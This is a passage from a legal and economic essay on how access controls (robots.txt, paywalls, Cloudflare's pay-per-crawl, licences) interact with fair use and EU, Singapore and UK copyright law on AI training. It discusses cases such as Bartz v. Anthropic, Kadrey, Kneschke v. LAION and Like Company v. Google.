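
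Some paywalls also leak. Until News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, secured its removal, a site called 12ft.io helped people read articles without paying.

### Charging for access

Large publishers can negotiate a licence and deliver their text directly, often through a software interface, so the developer doesn't have to crawl their sites. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year under one such deal, according to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*. The group, which campaigns for an open internet, notes that it is not always clear whether developers in these deals are paying for access to paywalled articles, for permission to train on them, or for permission to use them in answers.

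Licences can affect which crawlers a publisher allows. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde have allowed OpenAI's crawlers in robots.txt while disallowing others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) attributes this to licensing agreements.

A small newspaper has little chance of getting a meeting with OpenAI. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of an automatic alternative, which it described in Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025). The site owner sets one price per request and decides for each crawler whether to admit it free, charge it or block it. The system uses status code 402, "Payment Required", a part of the web's original machinery that sites had hardly used. With the price from the example in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a charged crawl of one article looks like this, leaving out the signature that accompanies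 each request:

```
GET /news/bridge.html

HTTP/2 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01

GET /news/bridge.html
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01

HTTP/2 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

The crawler requests a page and receives the price, then repeats the request with an agreement to pay and receives the page. It can skip the first request by stating the most it will pay, and it is charged only the site's price if that is lower. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. According to Cloudflare's *Error codes*, a request gets an error if it lacks a valid signature or offers the wrong amount.

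If a site chooses "charge" for a crawler that has no account with Cloudflare, the crawler is blocked, but its operator learns that a deal is possible. The system cannot collect payment from a crawler that it mistakes for a human reader.

The sums may disappoint small publishers. At a cent a page, a local paper with 50,000 articles would earn $500 from each crawler that took them all. A developer who crawled as many pages as Common Crawl's October 2026 archive holds would owe about $21.6 million. OpenAI could pay that, but it is more than a university laboratory could afford.

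The exchange also sets a price for fetching a page but no terms for using it, so paying does not settle whether the developer may train on the page. Cloudflare mentioned separate licences for training and search only as a later possibility.

Another problem with charging per fetch is that a crawler may fetch the same page many times. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare calculated that more than half of the traffic from crawlers it considers legitimate went to pages that had not changed. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a shift towards paying sites when an AI company uses their content in an answer, and the new system was in beta by the end of September. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains that the AI companies report their own use. Paying by use should match payment to value more closely, but publishers have to trust the companies' reports, whereas they can count fetches on their own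 servers.

### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of the change. It used the Internet Archive's saved copies to track robots.txt from 2016 to April 2024 on 14,000 websites drawn from three public training datasets. The share of the datasets' text from sites that fully refused at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and for news it reached nearly 45 per cent.

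By contrast, few ordinary websites publish a refusal of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that published a refusal ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic. Depending on the country, popular sites refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

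Many of the owners behind those refusals may not have chosen to refuse. In the Czech Republic, 78 per cent of the refusals came from a default setting, nearly all of them from one online-shop platform, Shoptet. Such defaults applied to 60 to 95 per cent of a company's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on applied to at most 2.1 per cent. Owners who do nothing may still object to crawlers. Of 203 professional artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt, and most wanted to refuse AI crawlers once they learned what it did.

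Cloudflare's defaults therefore matter a great deal. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that since July 2025 new sites on its network have blocked training crawlers unless the owner chooses otherwise. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that in August 2026 Cloudflare made refusal the default for sites that carry advertising.

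Cloudflare had also planned to block Googlebot on sites that refuse training, but dropped the idea in September. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites now block training, and that Cloudflare turns those blocks into a robots.txt rule, which Microsoft plans to honour in Bing from early 2027. Site owners therefore again rely on a request, rather than a block, for crawlers that serve both search and training.

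### What developers lose

Leaving out every site that refuses AI crawlers has so far done little damage to small general-purpose models. Fan and colleagues trained two language models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on equal amounts of text. One learned from a standard web dataset, and the other from the same dataset without the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which had supplied 8 per cent of it. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8 per cent. A third model, trained without those sites or the sites of 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6 per cent.

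The researchers think republished articles and smaller sites filled the gap. But the filtered model was worse at facts from tables and lists and at resisting false claims written to mislead it. Leaving out major medical publishers also reduced medical knowledge.

Those models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and a larger one might learn more from the missing text. The tests are also weak evidence about retrieval, where a developer may need today's article from the site that has it. Still, the results suggest that a single newspaper has little bargaining power over training and that a medical publisher whose text is hard to replace has more.

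Blocking also comes too late for text that crawlers have already collected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions built from Common Crawl, and found that 353,000 of the source sites' robots.txt files named Common Crawl's crawler. Since that crawler obeys robots.txt, the owners probably added the instruction after it had visited. Developers can choose to honour late refusals. Before training *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, its developers removed old data from sites that now refused crawlers.

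### What publishers lose

A large news site may lose some readers if it blocks AI crawlers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) followed 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which disallowed AI crawlers at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared the change in visits to each site after it disallowed crawlers with the change at sites that had not yet done so or never did. Within six weeks, visits fell by about 7 per cent relative to the comparison group.

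Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. For the source that tracks only human browsing, the plausible range was from a 14 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and traffic did not fall among news sites ranked 101st to 500th.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned newspapers less often after they blocked crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. I find it hard to see how this could happen so fast, because a refusal in 2023 did not remove articles from models already trained, and chatbots sent news sites few visitors at the time. The placebo tests do support the study, since giving sites random blocking dates produced no comparable drop. But the data end in May 2024, before Google put AI summaries at the top of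 its search results. A publisher deciding whether to block crawlers today would need newer evidence, and should distinguish between refusing a training crawler and refusing one that brings readers through links.

### Archives and researchers

Publishers who are angry at AI companies often refuse non-profit crawlers too. Longpre and colleagues studied the largest sources in one of their datasets and found that, in April 2024, sites that refused Common Crawl held 13.3 per cent of the text, the same share as sites that refused Anthropic. Sites that refused the Internet Archive held 3.2 per cent. Common Crawl's archive is used to train AI, so refusing it is understandable, but linguists and historians also use it.

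The loss can also distort research. Lawenda drew 10,000 random names from the official list of Slovak web addresses and found that 4.3 per cent of the working sites refused AI training. Among the working sites that appeared in Common Crawl's records, 2.9 per cent refused it. Sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler rarely enter its archive, so a researcher who uses the archive to count refusals will find too few.

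The pages that stay open are also an unrepresentative sample of the web. Lawenda cites *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which found that 60 per cent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, against 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A developer that respects every refusal therefore loses a much larger share of reputable news than of misinformation, unless it filters for quality or buys licences.

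## How access terms feed back into the fair-use answer

A developer blocked from scraping a site can do without the text, buy a licence, or take a copy from somebody who had no right to supply it. If the developer takes a pirated copy, a judge may count that against it when deciding whether the training was fair. If it buys a licence, publishers can cite the sale as proof that other developers could have paid too. In both cases, control over access would help decide the fair-use question, which is the best objection to treating access and fair use as separate questions.

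### Anthropic's pirated library

Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, most of them from two collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It then spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files in a central library, and its staff chose books from there for training.

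In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup analysed Anthropic's library of books separately from the training. He found it fair to scan books that Anthropic had paid for, because each scan replaced a paper copy. Anthropic argued that its pirated downloads were also fair because it had made them to train models. Alsup disagreed, because the company had meant to keep the files for good, for whatever uses it might find, and had kept some even after deciding not to train on them. He treated building such a library without paying as a separate use, and found that every pirated copy took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought.

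He also doubted that any developer could justify pirating books that were for sale, even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them. He called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing". He did not need to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept its files.

Judge Alsup ruled that the pirated copies in Anthropic's library infringed, but that the further copies Anthropic made for training did not. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as allowing training on legally purchased books but not on illegal ones. That is about right as practical advice to developers, but Alsup did not hold that training on a pirated book was itself unfair.

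Alsup sent the claims over Anthropic's pirated library to trial and let the books' copyright owners sue as a class. Statutory damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 books in the class. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the payment is about $3,000 a book before fees and costs, four times the ordinary statutory minimum. By mid-April, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the books. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the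 settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and reports several appeals against the approval.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the payment does not license future training. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Some authors wanted a licensing scheme, the deletion of models or an end to training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín found that these requests went beyond the settlement.

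Anthropic stated in the settlement that neither LibGen nor PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, it is paying $1.5 billion for obtaining and keeping copies it never used to train those models. That fits the view that getting a copy and training on it are separate matters.

Few website owners could put the same pressure on a developer. The class included only books that their owners had registered promptly with the Copyright Office, partly because statutory damages depend on timely registration, and most web pages are not registered. A newspaper web page that anyone can open is also very different from a pirated book. A subscriber-only article is more like a pirated book if a developer gets past the paywall to take it, because the developer could have paid.

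### Meta's downloads

Meta also took books from pirate libraries, after it gave up trying to license them. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria treated the downloading as a step towards training Llama and judged the two together. The authors suing Meta argued that piracy could never be fair use. He answered that this assumed the conclusion, because the fair-use test is what determines whether the copying was unlawful.

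He thought the source was relevant. It could count against Meta if the downloads had helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of that. It could also be a sign of bad faith, though he noted that the law on bad faith was unsettled and did not think bad faith would change the result. He left for later the authors' claim that Meta had uploaded parts of their books to other people while downloading.

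Alsup treated piracy more harshly than Chhabria did, but his approach does more to separate how a copy was obtained from whether training on it is fair use. Chhabria considered the source of the copy as part of the fair-use test, so it might change the result in a case with different facts.

### Whether bad behaviour counts

The idea that a copier's conduct matters to fair use comes from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the case over Gerald Ford's memoirs. The Supreme Court wrote that fair use "presupposes" good faith and fair dealing, and it counted it against The Nation that it had knowingly used a "purloined manuscript". But the memoirs were unpublished, and the excerpts had led Time to cancel its deal with the publisher, so The Nation would probably have lost anyway.

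Nine years later, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Court was less sure. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to license Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and released the parody even though the song's publisher refused. The Court said the refusal did not count against the group, because nobody needs permission for a fair use.

*Campbell* helps a developer that asks the Times for a licence, is turned down and trains on open pages anyway. It offers less guidance on a developer that gets its copy from someone who broke a promise. The Second Circuit considered that situation in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), which is unrelated to Ross Intelligence. Critics of NXIVM, which ran self-improvement courses, got its manual from a former student who had promised to keep it confidential, and quoted it in online articles. The court counted the breach of confidence against the critics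 but still found their use probably fair, because they quoted the manual to criticise it. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but thought good faith should not matter. The decision binds Judge Stein in the OpenAI case, unless later Supreme Court rulings have undermined it.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court left open whether good faith is generally a useful question in deciding fair use, because it would not have changed the outcome. Google had tried to license Java, failed to reach a deal and copied part of its interface anyway. The Court called doubts about the role of bad faith "justifiable", quoting Judge Pierre Leval's remark that copyright "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved".

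Ross's lawyers relied on these doubts at oral argument before the Third Circuit in June 2026. LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026) reports that Judge Bove asked about Ross's efforts to obtain Westlaw material. According to Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters replied that if bad faith ever mattered, it mattered here.

In a footnote that Brinsa describes, the panel wrote that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters, counted against Ross. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that this would violate Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo practitioner to ask about an account, and another used a student account and hid that he worked for a competitor.

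The footnote probably did not affect the result, since Ross had already lost on the fair-use factors of purpose and market harm. But it shows how access terms can enter a fair-use ruling, because the conduct looked bad partly on the ground that Westlaw's terms forbade it. If courts extended this reasoning, a site could ban AI training in its terms and then argue that any developer who had read them acted in bad faith, which would in effect let publishers write part of the fair-use test.

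Courts can avoid that by distinguishing lying to get access from ignoring an owner's wishes. An employee who poses as a solo practitioner has lied, but a developer that collects open pages against a newspaper's wishes has done roughly what 2 Live Crew did. Even lying need not affect fair use, because the victim may have other claims. Montgomery-Reeves notes, for example, that Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with its contracts as well as for copyright infringement.

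### When a lost licence fee counts as harm

Most developers do not pose as solo practitioners, so licence sales are likely to affect more cases than bad faith does. But the argument for counting a lost fee is circular, because a newspaper has lost the fee only if the developer owed it, which is true only if the training was not fair use.

Courts could avoid this circularity by ignoring licence fees altogether. But a journal that earns much of its income by licensing copies to companies could then lose that income without any judge counting the loss as harm.

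In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted the lost licensing fees as market harm because Texaco could easily have paid them through the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of many publishers. Judge Jacobs dissented, arguing that this reasoning was circular because courts could reject fair use only if there was a market to harm, and that market would form only if they rejected it.

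*Texaco* also involved copying that the court did not consider transformative. The Second Circuit reached a different result in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). When talks over a fee broke down, a publisher used small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band anyway. The court found the use transformative and held that the lost fee did not count, because an owner cannot block transformative uses by offering to sell licences for them. Judges Alsup and Chhabria applied much the same rule to AI training.

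Licence fees therefore matter most when the developer's claim to a transformative purpose is weak. Both Second Circuit decisions bind Stein. If he finds that training ChatGPT was highly transformative, the deals that news publishers have signed with other AI companies should have little effect on the training claims. They could matter a lot for the retrieval claims, where a chatbot's purpose is closer to a newspaper's.

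The trial ruling against Ross fits this pattern. Judge Bibas found the use not transformative, so he could count a market for training data. Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, quotes him calling a potential market in "data to train legal AIs" "obvious".

On appeal, Thomson Reuters pointed out that Ross had paid someone else for training material after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. That is good evidence that the material had a price, and it does not depend on deals that developers signed to avoid being sued. It is odd for a company to complain of losing a fee it turned down, but the Second Circuit would probably allow the complaint. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), a case about a Seinfeld trivia book, it held that owners do not lose a market by choosing not to enter it. Thomson Reuters also had a loss unrelated to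 licensing. It had used the headnotes to train its own search tool, and Ross's copying ended that exclusive advantage.

Before the argument, Jahner (2026) wrote in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the judges' analysis of market impact could reveal a lot about other AI cases. It did so for direct substitution, but it is less helpful on licensing because accounts of the opinion disagree about whether the panel relied on a licence market.

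Access barriers can make a licence market look stronger than it is. A developer that cannot get past a paywall may pay mainly for the text, but its lawyers will want the contract to permit training as well. A judge who sees only the total might treat it all as payment for permission to train, a mistake that Sag warned against in his OpenAI brief. Payments for text that a developer already has, or that anyone can fetch, are better evidence of a market for permission because they cannot be payments for access. They may still be payments to avoid a lawsuit, so they do not fully avoid the circularity problem.

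### An invented negotiation

The effect of a fair-use ruling on what a developer will pay for a licence depends on where else it can get the text. In an example with invented figures, a developer values a newspaper's archive at $10 million. It thinks that training without a licence carries a 30% chance of losing $20 million in court, so its expected loss is $6 million. A licence would supply the text and remove the legal risk.

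If the pages are open, the developer can train without a licence and expect to gain $4 million. It will therefore pay at most $6 million for a licence, since a higher price would leave it worse off than taking the risk. If fair use is certain, a licence removes no risk, so the developer will pay nothing.

Suppose the newspaper puts up an effective barrier around its archive and nobody else has a copy. The developer can't get it without a deal, so the developer will pay up to $10 million whether or not training is fair use.

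If another company can lawfully supply the text for $2 million, the developer will pay the newspaper at most $8 million for a licence while fair use is uncertain, and at most $2 million once it is certain. Those are the expected costs of training without the licence.

| Source of the text | Most the developer will pay if fair use is uncertain | Most it will pay if fair use is certain |
|---|---|---|
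| Open pages | $6 million | Nothing |
| Another supplier, for $2 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Only the newspaper, behind an effective barrier | $10 million | $10 million |

The general formula is:

```
ceiling = min(V, c + pL)
```

Here V is the value of the archive to the developer, c is the cost of getting the text without the newspaper's agreement, p is the probability of losing in court and L is the loss. The price would usually be below the ceiling, depending on how badly each side wants a deal.

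A ruling that training is fair use lowers the most the developer would pay by $6 million, unless the newspaper is the only source. In that case the developer would still pay up to $10 million, but all of it would be for the text. While the law is uncertain, it would pay only $4 million for the text without permission to train, because it would still face the $6 million legal risk. If freelancers own the copyright and the newspaper controls the site, the ruling therefore makes the freelancers' permission worthless and access through the newspaper more valuable.

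Suppose the developer could get past this barrier at an expected cost of $3 million, including engineering work and the risk of a section 1201 claim. The ceilings would then be $9 million and $3 million. So section 1201 can raise the price of an archive even if training on it is fair use and the barrier sometimes fails.

The example also shows how licence deals can lead to larger ones. Suppose several developers pay for similar archives, and publishers cite those deals in court as proof of a market. If this developer then puts its chance of losing at 0.4, its expected loss rises to $8 million, and so does the most it will pay for open pages. The next deals may be larger even though the archive is the same and no court has ruled, and publishers can cite those deals too.

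### How far the separation survives

The objection is partly right. A judge may have to ask how a developer got its copy and what other developers pay for licences before deciding whether the training was fair. But these facts matter only where copyright law makes them relevant. Anthropic's downloads counted because downloading a book makes a copy, and licence fees can count because section 107 requires courts to consider the market. A newspaper cannot make training unfair just by refusing permission, as *Campbell* shows.

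Fair use has less legal effect on access than access terms have on fair use. A ruling that training is fair use would lower what many developers are willing to pay, but it would not entitle them to access the text.

The questions of fair use and access control are hardest to separate when one publisher controls the text, sells licences for it and faces a product with a similar purpose, such as a chatbot that uses the publisher's live news feed to answer questions about the day's events. By restricting access, the publisher helps create the licence market, and lost fees from that market may then count against fair use. The questions are much easier to separate when a developer trains a general model on pages anyone can open, since it did not have to pirate them or pay for access.

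## Laws that tie permission to train to the publisher's terms

In the European Union, unlike in the United States, a newspaper can often make AI training on its work copyright infringement just by objecting to it. EU law lets companies copy open web pages for data analysis, which probably includes AI training, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. Whether the copying is lawful may therefore depend on a line in robots.txt. Singapore, by contrast, makes contractual bans on such copying void. The United Kingdom allows such copying without a licence only for non-commercial research.

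### The two European exceptions

EU law lists in advance the uses that need no permission, whereas American judges decide fair use case by case. A 2019 copyright directive, which each member state had to write into its own law, added two exceptions for text and data mining to the list. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

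Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, that mine material for scientific research. They must have lawful access to it, for example through a subscription or because anyone can read it online. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining is unenforceable. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that governments need not arrange compensation for the owners, since the directive assumes they will suffer little harm.

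Anyone, including a company, can rely on Article 4 for any purpose. It also requires lawful access, and it does not apply if the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by a machine-readable notice for material online. A company that copies a page despite a valid reservation normally needs a licence.

Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story is French and its site is open to everyone. An AI company in Paris may copy and analyse the story unless the newspaper has validly reserved its rights against mining. After a valid reservation, the same copying infringes, even though the page is still open to everyone. A French university could copy the story for research with or without a reservation. If the newspaper puts the story behind a paywall and the company bypasses it, the company lacks lawful access and cannot use the exception.

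A publisher's terms can take away permission to train, but the publisher doesn't have to send pages to those who have permission. Researchers come closest to having a claim in Hohfeld's sense. A recital in vLex's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) covers people who are entitled to use a copyright exception but are blocked by a digital lock. Copyright owners may choose how to help them, and governments should step in if the owners do nothing. That could help a university that already subscribes to a journal, but it doesn't entitle a university to a subscription.

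A late reservation may also matter more in Europe than in America. If a developer fetches a newspaper's pages in March and the newspaper objects in April, the objection has no effect on fair use in America. In Europe, Article 4 lets the developer keep the March copies for as long as the mining requires. But training on them in June makes new copies, and the newspaper could argue that its reservation covers those, which the directive neither confirms nor rules out.

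### The AI Act and its code of practice

A newspaper usually cannot tell whether a developer has respected its reservation, because it cannot see the training data. The EU's AI Act therefore gives regulators part of the job of enforcement. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have needed a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting reservations under Article 4. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that a breach can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can also take the model off the European market.

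Copyright law generally covers only copying within a country's borders, so EU copyright law may not apply to the copying if a developer trains a model in Texas and sells it in Germany. The preamble to the AI Act says the duty to respect publishers' reservations applies wherever the training took place. If regulators enforce it that way, a Hungarian news site's reservation will matter to American developers, though the Act itself gives the site no claim for damages.

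A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duty. Those who sign its copyright chapter promise that the crawlers gathering their training data will follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals. They also promise not to circumvent paywalls or other effective technical measures. If a signatory ignores robots.txt, that can therefore be evidence that it has broken the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

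Developers still need to know which other signals count. In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on a list of accepted protocols, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). The candidate protocols use different vocabularies, and the AIPREF working group had not agreed on a common one. Paul Keller, who wrote the analysis, warns that without open standards, the opt-out could become the basis for new intermediaries that charge for access to the open web.

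### What a machine has to be able to read

The main case on the form of a reservation concerns a stock photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image descriptions, each with a link to the image. To check whether a description was accurate, LAION downloaded the image and had software compare the two. In 2021 it did this with Kneschke's photograph, using a copy from the website of an agency that sold his work. He sued for an order against the copying.

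The agency's terms of use banned automated programs from accessing the site for purposes such as indexing, scraping and caching. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, so it did not have to decide whether these terms were a valid reservation. It suggested that they were, reasoning that language models can interpret ordinary sentences.

Hamburg's appeal court also ruled for LAION, on 10 December 2025, but it disagreed about the terms. According to the court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both exceptions. The agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own because he had used the agency to market his pictures, but it was not machine-readable. Open Future explains that the court requires a reservation that software can interpret well enough to exclude the reserved material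 automatically. The terms failed because they were in ordinary language and never mentioned text and data mining. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, no software in 2021 could have worked out that they covered it.

The appeal court judged the terms by the technology of 2021, so the same wording might be a valid reservation today. This is sensible in one way, since a company that sells software for reading contracts can hardly claim that its crawler cannot read a website's terms. But it also means that a notice can gain legal force without any change to its wording. Nobody can say exactly when that happens, so a developer would have to guess from what date it should have understood each site's terms. The directive's preamble adds to the confusion by listing a website's terms and conditions among its examples of machine-readable means.

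Courts elsewhere disagree too. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a scraping ban written on an ordinary policy web page. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, points out that the opt-out cannot work uniformly across the EU's single market if countries differ on what counts as "appropriate". A publisher that wants to be safe should use both robots.txt and written terms that mention text and data mining by name.

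The Hamburg ruling also leaves open whether a platform's reservation counts as its users' own. Kneschke had chosen the agency to sell his pictures, so it was natural to treat its reservation as his. Reddit's users have not asked it to market their posts, so a developer could argue that Reddit's robots.txt reflects Reddit's wishes and not those of the rights holders. A freelancer who objects to training but writes for a site with no reservation has the reverse problem, because the freelancer cannot edit the site's files.

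Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported afterwards that the court was poised to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for the German court's decision. If it refers the case, the EU Court of Justice will have to define "machine-readable".

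### Whether mining includes training

Opting out of the mining exception matters only if the exception covers AI training. The appeal court in the LAION case said that the exception does not exclude training, although LAION had not trained a model on the photograph. A Munich court was stricter in November 2025, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the exception covers copying to build a training dataset but not the copying involved in training the model. The model in that case had memorised lyrics and reproduced them in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed. If the ruling stands and other courts apply it broadly, developers will need licences for training whether or not rights holders have opted out.

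Kneschke also made an argument that resembles the market-dilution theory in American cases. He said that AI training would let machines replace human creators, or at least make it much harder for those creators to earn money in competition with free images. According to the Hamburg judgment of 2024, as reproduced by Dalloz Actualité (2024), he based this on the EU's three-step test. Under that test, an exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

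In November 2026, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice concluded that the three-step test does not take training outside the exception. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that the adviser accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. American judges may count such a loss against fair use. In Europe, owners can protect that market by reserving their rights, so courts have less reason to reject the exception because of lost fees.

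### Like Company v. Google

That adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion in the first case about generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and mentioned local critics, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

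Like Company sued over a right that the EU created for press publishers in 2019 and that American publishers do not have. The right covers internet companies' online use of press publications, but not the facts in them. It is separate from the authors' copyright, so a newspaper can sue even if a freelancer owns the article.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar also thought that training was not an "online use" of a press publication. He still addressed training, and said that the mining exception generally permits it.

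The Advocate General's main advice was about articles that a chatbot retrieves when it answers a question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, sets out two ways in which a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right. It can obtain the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing an effective technical measure such as a paywall, or it can reuse the article's wording or manner of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that Like Company's own example probably fails the second test, because Like Company had not written the material that Gemini invented, even though that material may have misled the user.

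On this view, access can decide whether retrieval infringes as well. If Gemini told a commuter in Budapest why a bridge was shut, using only facts from an open page, the answer would probably be lawful. If Google had got past a paywall to reach the page, the copies it made along the way could infringe even if the answer were identical. In the United States, getting past the paywall would normally create a separate claim under section 1201.

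Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open has implicitly agreed to their use, much as OpenAI argues in New York. Szpunar disagreed. According to Schrepel, Szpunar noted that the same Google bots gather pages for search and for the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also become less visible in search results. A publisher may therefore leave its articles open to protect its search visibility, even if it objects to the chatbot's use of them.

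Yet Szpunar also wrote that his approach leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that these two observations conflict. A publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another newspaper's report. The objection is strong for ordinary news that many sites carry, but weaker for an exclusive story or for a chatbot company that does not also run the dominant search engine.

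Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges. The Court had already sent the case to its Grand Chamber, which hears important cases. Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller, say the Grand Chamber heard argument on 10 March 2026. As of early December, the Court had not ruled.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The exception covers commercial use and has no opt-out. A contract term that excludes or restricts it is void, so a newspaper in Singapore cannot prevent training through its terms of service.

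But the developer must have lawful access. In the Act's own example, someone who circumvents a paywall cannot use the exception. Someone who knowingly copies from a pirate site generally cannot use it either, so it would not have covered Anthropic's downloads from LibGen either. The developer may use the copies only for the analysis, and may share them only to let others check the results or to collaborate on research, so a company that sells scraped articles as a dataset would need a different defence.

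Terms of service can still matter in Singapore. Someone who breaks a database's terms to get in may lack lawful access, unless the Act makes the broken term void. If a newspaper allows each subscriber one account and a developer borrows someone else's, the newspaper has a good argument that the developer lacked lawful access. If it bans all crawlers, a court would have to decide whether the term controls access or effectively bans analysis. American judges face much the same problem when they distinguish terms about how someone accesses data from terms about why.

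Since 2014, the United Kingdom has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot remove that permission. The researcher does not have to belong to a university, but the rule does not cover a company training a commercial model.

In December 2024 the British government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, close to the European model. Musicians and authors campaigned against it. Only 3 per cent of respondents to the online survey supported it, while 88 per cent wanted developers to get a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option. It left the law unchanged while it gathered more evidence.

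The strict British rule gives owners little protection against training abroad. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its image model in Britain. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures.

### What each choice costs

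| System | Is training allowed without a licence? | Is lawful access required? | Can stated terms remove permission? | Can technical barriers still be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | If it is fair use | Not as a fixed condition, though the source may count | No, but breaking them may be a breach of contract | Yes |
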